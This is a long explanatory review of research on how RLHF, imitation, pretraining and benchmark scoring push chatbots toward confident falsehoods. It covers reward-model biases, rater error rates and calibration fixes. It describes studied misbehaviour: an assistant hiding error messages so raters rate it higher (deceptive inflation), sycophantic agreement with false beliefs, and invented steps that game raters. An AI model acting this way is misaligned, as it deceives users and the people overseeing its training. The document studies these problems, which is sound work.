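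Suppose 60% of raters prefer the assured reply to the hedged one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two replies' scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of the assured reply rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the optimal policy gives the assured one about 98% of the time. With β at 0.5 the figure is 69%, and with β at 1 it is 60%, the same as the raters' split.

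The other 40% of raters may have chosen as they did because they noticed that the step about the steam button was made up. Even then, the optimal policy would include that step 98% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting point. If supervised fine-tuning had left the assured reply with only a 1% chance, the same preference would raise it to about 37%. The formula favours whatever most raters prefer, so a 60% preference for the honest reply would make the chatbot honest 98% of the time. These figures describe the optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach. Developers also often rescale the scores, which changes the effect of any given β.

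Amplification makes the kinds of reply that raters chose more common. Over-optimisation goes further, because the reward model's score keeps rising while the reply gets worse for the user. Suppose the chatbot knows four steps for certain and has to invent any others. Each true step adds 1 point to both the expected reward and the reply's value to the user. Each invented step adds 0.2 to the expected reward but lowers the value to the user by 3, because it is false. A reply with one invented step has an expected reward of 4.2 and a value of 1. With six invented steps, the expected reward rises to 5.2 and the value falls to −14.

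In that example the reward model predicts the raters correctly, but the raters miss errors. A reward model can also mispredict the raters. If raters saw only replies with three to six steps and tended to pick the longer ones, the reward model might give its highest score to a reply with thirty steps, which any rater would reject. New comparisons on the chatbot's latest replies would correct this fault, because raters would see the thirty steps, but would not fix the problem of invented steps, which raters would miss again.

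This difference limits what developers can learn from the check by Bai and colleagues, who trained two preference models on separate halves of their comparisons and looked for the point where the models' scores diverged. The check can expose quirks of one model or one half of the data, but not an error that raters in both halves overlooked, because both models would reward it.

### Errors that start in pretraining

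Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* (April 2026) that hallucination originates in next-word prediction. Their proof connects writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

The recognition task is a test made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of random false ones. A language model can take this test without any further training. It counts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

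error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. It is usually tiny beside |E|, since a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares two shares: the part of the model's own output that lies above the threshold, and the part of the training text that does. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test and the two correction terms are small, about 20% or more of what it writes must be false.

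The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its share of the model's output is at least twice its share of the test. The true statements that the model rejects make up twice as large a share of the training text as of the test. A calibrated model puts about that share of its own output below the 1/|E| threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because few of the statements there are true and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

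Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model put too much or too little of its output above the threshold, scaling the probabilities above it by a common factor would improve the model's fit to the text, and training would tend to make that change. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to text, not the confidence it expresses.

Kalai and colleagues' proof of the result about facts that appear only once in training, given in their supplement, also uses an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of how much lies outside the sample. In the earlier example, where 20% of birthdays appear once, the model will never have seen about 20% of the birthdays it has to supply, and it cannot infer them from patterns in the others.

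The full bound subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ from that 20%, where N is the number of training examples about birthdays. For a perfectly calibrated model, this leaves about 18% with a hundred million examples and about 8% with a million, so the bound is strong only with a great deal of text. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so the argument can't yield a much higher minimum.

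The theorem still holds when the training text includes "I don't know", because a model that fits the text well gives answers about as often as they appear in the text. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would fit the text very badly. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and sets no minimum error rate for a chatbot after later training. Kalai and colleagues say an aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

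Chatbots invent references to books and articles even though most publications appear in several places online, so the rarity of facts does not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such facts less well than databases do. Their analysis covers this kind of error too, because a model that represents something badly will misclassify it.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

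Later training aims to correct these errors, and the *Nature* paper names RLHF among the methods that have reduced them. It explains their persistence by the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an answer to which the model assigns even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

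Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. In WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. The rubric assigns 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem. A plain "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4. WildBench is the closest of the ten to a rater's judgement of helpfulness, and its instructions create an incentive to guess even if the grader catches every error.

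Two OpenAI models illustrate how much accuracy scores can hide. The researchers gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But when the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, getting 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining in the ordinary test had lowered its share of correct answers by about six percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56.

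The paper's remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question, an arrangement it calls an open rubric. If a correct answer earns 1, an error costs L and abstaining earns 0, then guessing pays when p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means when p exceeds this threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3, and 90% when L is 9. In ordinary accuracy scoring, L is 0, so the threshold is 0%.

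If the invented rater with k at 3 catches every error, as a test with an answer key normally would, the threshold is the same 75%. If they catch only one error in five, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average, compared with zero under accuracy scoring. Raters who miss most errors can therefore encourage guessing more strongly than the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The paper does not make this comparison, but it does report that AI judges sometimes pass long, incorrect answers even in mathematics, so an answer key does not guarantee that the grader catches every error.

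In February 2026 the researchers tested open rubrics on four frontier models. The open rubric offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as announcing a penalty. The researchers scored each model on SimpleQA with and without a simple check to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score without the check and then with it.

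| Model | Ordinary question, accuracy | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

With ordinary questions, the check reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. With the open rubric, it improved every score. The comparison at L = 0 is less striking than it looks, because the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

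The models abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but they were still overconfident. With L at 3 or 9 and no check, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would lead developers to adopt. It involved no training, so it does not measure how much accuracy scoring has contributed to hallucination in released chatbots. It also used single questions with short answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that dividing replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

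Accounts of this research differ on the role of training. According to the abstract of the 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues, "training and evaluation procedures" reward guessing. A summary of a talk by Santosh Vempala, who worked with them on the theory, makes the stronger claim that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, makes hallucination worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. This need not contradict the *Nature* paper's praise of RLHF, because post-training also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a pass-or-fail score would give no credit for abstaining, whatever human raters prefer.

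### Learning to assert by imitation

John Schulman of OpenAI blamed a different stage of training, fine-tuning on example answers, in a talk on truthfulness in spring 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a store of facts and said fine-tuning teaches the model how to use them. If an example answer gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction and the model has already stored that fact, it learns to answer from its stored facts. If the example gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has not stored that fact, it learns to make up an answer, even though the example is correct.

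OpenAI acknowledged this mismatch between trainer and model when it launched ChatGPT. Suppose the writers can answer 95% of the questions they see and the model can answer only 60%. A model that imitates their habits perfectly will answer 95% of the time, so it will answer at least 35% of the questions without knowing the answer. More examples of the same kind would improve the imitation but not close the gap in knowledge.

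Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's argument at greater length and limited it to cases where a user wants a fact from the model's memory. It does not apply when the user supplies a text to summarise or asks for a story. Goldberg also described the reverse problem, in which a model trained on another model's replies may learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer, because the other model could not answer them.

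Adding examples of doubt to the fine-tuning data only partly solves the problem. The examples can teach the model the words for expressing uncertainty, admitting a mistake or questioning a premise, but their writers don't know what the model knows, so they can't show it when to use those words. Schulman's answer was reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own answers and learns from the scores where its knowledge ends. Goldberg suggests a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but adds that this is hard to get right. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so Goldberg would first teach it the phrase by imitation.

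Goldberg's argument looks like the opposite of Almeida's claim that optimising for human preference is the source of hallucination, but the two differ mainly in what they assume about scoring. Goldberg assumes that made-up answers will score badly in the long run, which amounts to a high d. With d at 1 and k at 3, reinforcement learning would teach a model to abstain whenever it was less than 75% sure. With d at 0.2 and k unchanged, the same algorithm would teach it to answer everything, reinforcing the habit it had picked up from imitation.

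Schulman gave several reasons in the talk why RLHF had not yet solved the problem, according to The Decoder. Raters may lack the information to check a statement, and long answers often mix true and false claims, in an extreme case one error in a hundred lines of code. A reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer people will prefer, but doesn't measure well how much more correct that answer is. In Schulman's words, RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He was therefore defending reinforcement learning with a good score more than RLHF as OpenAI then practised it.

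Schulman also included cases where a model continues a mistake it made earlier, as the chatbot might after its first instruction about the steam button. To prevent this, fine-tuning data would need examples of an assistant taking back its own advice. Trainers who write both sides of a conversation and check their facts rarely have a reason to write such examples.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning may change what a model knows. If training adjusts the whole network, the model may learn that the film is called *Solo*. Goldberg had already allowed for this, but considered memorising individual answers harmless and not very useful, because the model is meant to handle questions it has never seen. Experiments that vary how many unfamiliar facts the examples contain can test how far the model generalises the habit of answering.

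The second reader pointed to InstructGPT, where supervised fine-tuning alone had produced fewer hallucinations than fine-tuning followed by RLHF. Another replied that the difference was small and appeared only in the largest model. The result is also weak evidence against Schulman's argument, because Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations on tasks where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, and Goldberg had left such tasks out. The result does count against any claim that reinforcement learning always makes a fine-tuned model more truthful.

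### Raters who see only part of what happened

The hypothetical rater misses errors at a fixed rate, for no stated reason. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason. It assumes that raters see only part of what a system did and judge it by what they think probably happened, given what they can see.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the second installation then fails, the log doesn't mention it, so the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation. A rater who doesn't suspect concealment strongly enough prefers the clean log to one with an error message, and RLHF then teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

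To define the problem in general, the researchers write G for the true value of what the assistant did and G_obs for the value the rater expects from what they saw. When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error, E⁺. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error, E⁻. Averaging over everything a policy does gives:

apparent value = true value + average E⁺ − average E⁻

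RLHF maximises the apparent value. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if it reduces underestimation but also lowers true value. For example, an assistant is overjustifying if it prints a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next step.

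According to the main theorem, a policy that looks best to the raters but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look it. This follows from the equation: the first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower. The theorem assumes that the same events always give the rater the same view. The researchers add that training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, leads to the same result.

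Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" to mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that does not require intention. In the example, that outcome is a high score.

The reply about the coffee machine fits this account if the earlier arithmetic uses the rater's belief that a step will work instead of the model's chance of being right. Suppose a working step is worth +1 to the rater and a false one −3. A rater who thinks the step about the steam button is 90% likely to work values it at 0.9 − 0.3, or +0.6. The step is false, so its true value is −3 and the overestimation error is 3.6. The rater prefers the step to an abstention whenever they believe it is more than 75% likely to work, the same threshold as before. Confident wording would increase the reward if it raised that belief.

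Applying Lang and colleagues' argument to a chatbot's confident guesses extends their paper, which leaves out the case where an AI influences raters by telling them what happened. In their model, the rater's view depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the assistant claims. They expect a chatbot's own reports to be a further problem.

Their experiments are also small, using simulated raters and a few possible actions, and they trained no language model. In the example with hidden errors, the assistant switched between hiding and not hiding them exactly where the theory predicted. In the example with long logs, the predictions held except in four cases. Giving the learning algorithm a correct account of what the raters could see produced the truly best policy in three of four tests. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors, because the raters' choices were compatible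 with more than one view of what they valued.

If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. A rater who had learned that this chatbot invents half of its button presses, for example, would discount the next one it reported. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic and add that no real person calculates expected values as their model requires. They regard their assumptions as generous to raters and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

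### Where the arguments disagree

In all of these arguments, false answers result from optimising a target that does not distinguish knowledge from a lucky or plausible guess. The arguments differ on what that target is, which leads to different predictions.

If next-word prediction causes confident falsehoods, a base model should make most of its errors on facts that its training text rarely contained. If the cause is imitation, unsupported answers should become more common after supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, and less common when developers remove those examples. If the cause is accuracy scoring, models should abstain less when developers train or select them by accuracy, even if no rater sees a reply. If the cause is human ratings, RLHF should make a chatbot more assertive mainly on claims that raters can't check, and may make it more accurate on claims they can. A test that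 pooled the two kinds of claim could show an overall improvement even if the uncheckable claims got worse.

These causes can operate in the same chatbot. Pretraining can supply the eight-second press, imitation can teach the chatbot to give a full set of steps every time, and raters can then fail to mark the answer down. Removing one cause might leave the answer unchanged, so an experiment that changes only one stage of training may underestimate that stage's importance.

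Unlike the theories about pretraining and accuracy scoring, the argument that RLHF rewards confident falsehoods depends on several assumptions about raters that can't be derived mathematically. One is the value raters put on an honest "I don't know", which was zero in the earlier calculation. If raters dislike abstentions enough to score them at −0.5, the probability of being right at which a guess earns more than abstaining falls from 75% to 63%, even when raters catch every error. Another assumption is whether raters add up the merits of a long reply or reject all of it for one mistake, since the two rules have opposite implications for length.

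The most important unknown is how often raters notice errors, and whether the wording of a reply changes that. Some experimental evidence suggests that people miss more errors in assertive text. Even a small effect could matter. With k at 3, if raters catch 30% of errors, a claim that is certain to be false gets an average reward of −0.2, and the chatbot does better by abstaining. If a more assured tone lowers the rate to 20%, the same claim gets an average of +0.2.

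## Experiments on what human raters and reward models prefer

In the last section's calculation, the effect of training depended on how often raters notice errors and whether a confident tone makes them notice fewer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured both with paid crowdworkers.

### Errors that raters miss

The researchers used three writing tasks: summarising a news article, describing a product from its specification, and answering a how-to question. In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, including false claims, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups mattered because people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

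A statistical model then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, far more than false claims or statements that misrepresented the text in the prompt. Raters may have cared little about false claims or failed to notice them, but a reward model trained on such scores would be much the same in either case. The result is less favourable to honesty than the earlier arithmetic, in which an abstention scored 0 and a caught error −3. However, a typical refusal here was "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", and raters might give a higher score to a reply that admits ignorance and says where to look.

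The second experiment changed how sure the replies sounded. The researchers gave five chatbots a hidden instruction to answer cautiously, answer with authority, use simple language or use complex language. They also collected replies without an instruction of this kind. One group scored the quality of the 1,500 replies, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because an instruction could change the real number of errors, the researchers also labelled 300 replies themselves for each type of error. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the figures below exclude refusals.

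| Instruction | Replies with a false claim, according to crowdworkers | Replies with a false claim, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest false claims in the assertive replies and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the actual order. The researchers noticed that the cautious replies tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

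Even if every mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the assertive replies that contained a false claim, 21% of the ordinary ones and 57% of the cautious ones. For the invented rater who deducts 3 points for a caught error, guessing is always the better choice when the detection rate is below 25%, as it is for assertive and ordinary replies. These crowdworkers were told to look for factual errors and to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, so raters who only pick the better reply probably catch fewer.

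The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 labels cover five kinds of reply, about 60 each, so 24.6% is about 14 replies. They also acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

Perceived assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertive wording raises quality scores, since good replies may also strike people as more assertive. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that wording matters, since the cautious replies got the lowest quality scores and the assertive ones scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones. But the instructions changed more than tone, as the jump in refusals shows.

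The evidence on RLHF itself is weaker. At the same quality score, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The researchers mainly compared it with Command, a model that Cohere tuned on preference scores without the same reinforcement learning step. They call the finding preliminary. The two models also differ in size and training data, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

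*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives some reasons why raters rely on surface features. They take shortcuts under time pressure, and a forced choice hides their uncertainty. When a reply has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever stands out. In the five-step reply about the coffee machine, completeness stands out more than the one false step.

### How length and wording change belief

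Before raters choose a reply, they form a belief about whether it is right. Lang and colleagues' argument depends on that belief, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured it directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with a chatbot's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations.

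One measure of participants' success is how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. With ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59% to 60%, while the chatbots' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained information about errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

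The researchers then varied the explanation while keeping the answer the same. The versions began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and each opening was used in a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation and a long one. For GPT-3.5, the short explanations had a median of 34 words and the long ones 115.

In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to count as a real change. By the same logic, five steps for the descaling light would seem more credible than two sentences, whether or not the extra steps work. Participants did not choose between replies, so the experiment shows that length affects belief but is only indirect evidence that it affects reward.

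The chatbot's wording also strongly affected people's confidence in its answers, and "I am not sure" lowered it in all three versions of the experiment. The researchers also selected the cases where the wording happened to match the chatbot's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the chatbot's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they usually knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

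### Convincing wrong answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines choices between true and false replies. Sycophancy here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief.

In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", Sharma and colleagues first looked for patterns in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model using only these labels predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on new pairs, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose replies that GPT-4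 judged more truthful.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. That effect is small in a single comparison, but reinforcement learning can enlarge it, as it did with the 60% preference in the earlier example.

For a second test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply agreeing with the user. To make the false replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one an Anthropic preference model scored highest.

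The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the full false reply above a short correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the false reply usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The false replies were close to a worst case, because the researchers had selected them from thousands of candidates.

Human raters did better than chance but also sometimes preferred the false reply. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of a false reply and an explained correction, and they chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because none of them was the user who held the false belief and they could not always tell which argument was right.

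The researchers also used the Claude 2 preference model to filter replies from a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies it scored highest out of 4,096 were still sycophantic. A filter that always preferred true replies would have reduced this to about 25%, so the preference model often scored a sycophantic reply above a true one.

### Reward models and stated confidence

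Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. They took RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and ended the replies with a line such as "Confidence: 9". They chose the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before the prompt explained the scale.

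The table shows two of the tested models. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a chatbot trained by direct preference optimisation, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies: better one wins | 92% | 75% |
| Better reply with low number, worse reply with high number: better one wins | 41% | 64% |
| Better reply with either number: high number wins | 97% | 60% |
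| Worse reply with either number: high number wins | 87% | 59% |

The last two rows compare a reply with itself, so only the stated confidence differs. ArmoRM scored the high-confidence version higher for 97% of the better replies, as it should, but also for 87% of the worse ones. When the worse reply stated high confidence and the better reply stated low confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse reply higher more than half the time. Tulu 2 DPO's bias towards high confidence was much weaker, but it was just as strong for worse replies as for better ones.

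The test is artificial, since chatbots seldom end a message with a number, and a worse reply in RewardBench isn't always false. Still, it shows that stating high confidence can raise a reply's score when nothing else in the reply changes.

### Two corrections: PPO-M and PPO-C

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to training with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Neither requires anyone to check which answers are true.

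PPO-M corrects the reward model before the chatbot's training begins. The researchers take pairs of replies with a known preference and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each reply. They then train the reward model further to minimise this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term falls when high confidence raises the score of the better reply, and the second falls when low confidence raises the score of the worse one. Before this training, one reward model scored 94% of the worse replies in RewardBench higher with a high confidence number than with a low one. After training, it did so for 38%, and its choices between the original replies had hardly changed.

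PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during the chatbot's training. For prompts that ask for a confidence level, the training program removes the confidence line, scores the remaining reply and calculates:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score without the confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. A reply with an r₀ of 1.5 gets a final score of 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. A reply with an r₀ of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%.

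The researchers trained two models with about eight billion parameters or slightly fewer, one from the Llama 3 family and one from Mistral, and gave them six tests. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. These are the Llama results when the model answered without first reasoning step by step, with calibration error followed by accuracy:

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
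|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.093, 87% | 0.068, 91% | 0.027, 90% | 0.032, 91% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208, 72% | 0.173, 76% | 0.121, 77% | 0.046, 77% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.461, 41% | 0.425, 47% | 0.399, 47% | 0.349, 45% |

Calibration error was lower than with ordinary PPO in 23 of 24 comparisons for PPO-M and in all 24 for PPO-C. The comparisons covered both models and all six tests, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the Llama model scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, so the corrections did little harm to general quality.

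Much of the gain seems to come from lower confidence overall, with little improvement in telling which answers are wrong. On TruthfulQA, by the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, the Llama model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with ordinary PPO, 58% with PPO-M and 49% with PPO-C.

Both corrections also inherit the raters' mistakes, because they treat the preferred or high-scoring reply as deserving confidence. If the five-step reply about the coffee machine scores above average, PPO-C gives it a bonus for claiming 90% confidence, even though one step is false.

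The researchers report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. It did so in eight of the 12 Mistral comparisons, but calibration error fell in nine of the 12 Llama comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. A chatbot that nearly always claims high confidence becomes better calibrated if it gets more answers right.

### The penalty for doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. They used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86. Given the gap between plain and hedged openings, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the plain one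 more than 99% of the time.

The comparisons used to train this reward model show a much milder preference. In the four training datasets, hedged replies won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Emphatic replies did slightly worse than plain ones, so raters seem to dislike doubt but not to particularly like emphasis. These results are not strictly comparable with the test of the reward model, because that test changed only the opening words, while replies in the datasets differ in many ways besides their hedges.

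Dropping a hedge is enough to make a reply sound certain. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. In a later version, participants learned after each of 50 questions whether they had been right to rely on the chatbot. Among the first 20 questions, one group saw five emphatic wrong answers and another saw five hedged correct ones. On the questions where the wording matched accuracy, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%. Early overconfidence therefore did more lasting harm to participants' decisions than early caution.

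In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the old OpenAssistant reward model and four newer public ones, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers on tests of knowledge and reasoning. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge significantly more often than with it. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

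The researchers reduced this bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the average difference, and removed that component before the model calculated a score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still favoured directness on questions where they could pick the right answer, and favoured hedging where they could not.

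The same method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model got right unaided, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and removing the bias also made them less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right. These tests used questions with known answers and reward models that anyone can download. Reward models inside commercial laboratories may behave differently.

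### Biases copied from raters and biases added by the reward model

OpenAI remarked that its human trainers preferred longer answers. Hosking and colleagues' raters also preferred longer replies, up to the point where repetition became a problem. A reward model may reproduce such a preference, exaggerate it or develop one that the raters never had. Researchers can tell which has happened by showing people and the reward model the same pairs of replies, with the two replies in each pair differing in only one feature.

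*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect which replies people and reward models prefer. Vagueness here means making many unspecific claims where a few specific ones would be better. GPT-4o rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, and also rewrote the originals so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

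The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists mostly from their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two replies used a list, that reply was preferred 65.5% of the time. In the test, the reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and the majority of people usually agreed.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, even though replies with jargon had won only 54.4% of the relevant comparisons in the training data. The preference for vagueness also complicates the idea that rewarding multi-part answers produces false ones. "Clean it regularly, check the settings and use good water" makes three claims about the coffee machine that are all likely to be correct, but the advice is unlikely to turn off the light.

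Some of the apparent exaggeration would occur even in a perfectly fitted reward model. If raters choose jargon 54.4% of the time, the correct score gap is about 0.18, and a model with that gap gives jargon the higher score every time. Counting wins therefore makes a mild bias look strong, but it doesn't explain why people and reward models would have opposite preferences. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

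Leng and colleagues added confidence scores to replies, and the reward models' preference for high scores is the clearest case of a bias that raters did not directly supply. Preference datasets seldom contain replies that end with a confidence score, so raters had little chance to reward high ones. The reward models must have extended some other pattern, perhaps a preference for assured language. The penalty for hedging probably comes partly from raters and partly from the reward model, since raters marked hedged replies down, but less heavily than the OpenAssistant model's scores imply.

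New comparisons can correct a reward model's bias only if people don't share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected reply had the exaggerated feature, and the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, where the reward models had already been no more biased than people.

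Correcting a bias in reward models can also create a new one. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to a school mathematics question. The correct answer was either concise or written out at nearly three times the length. The old OpenAssistant model favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

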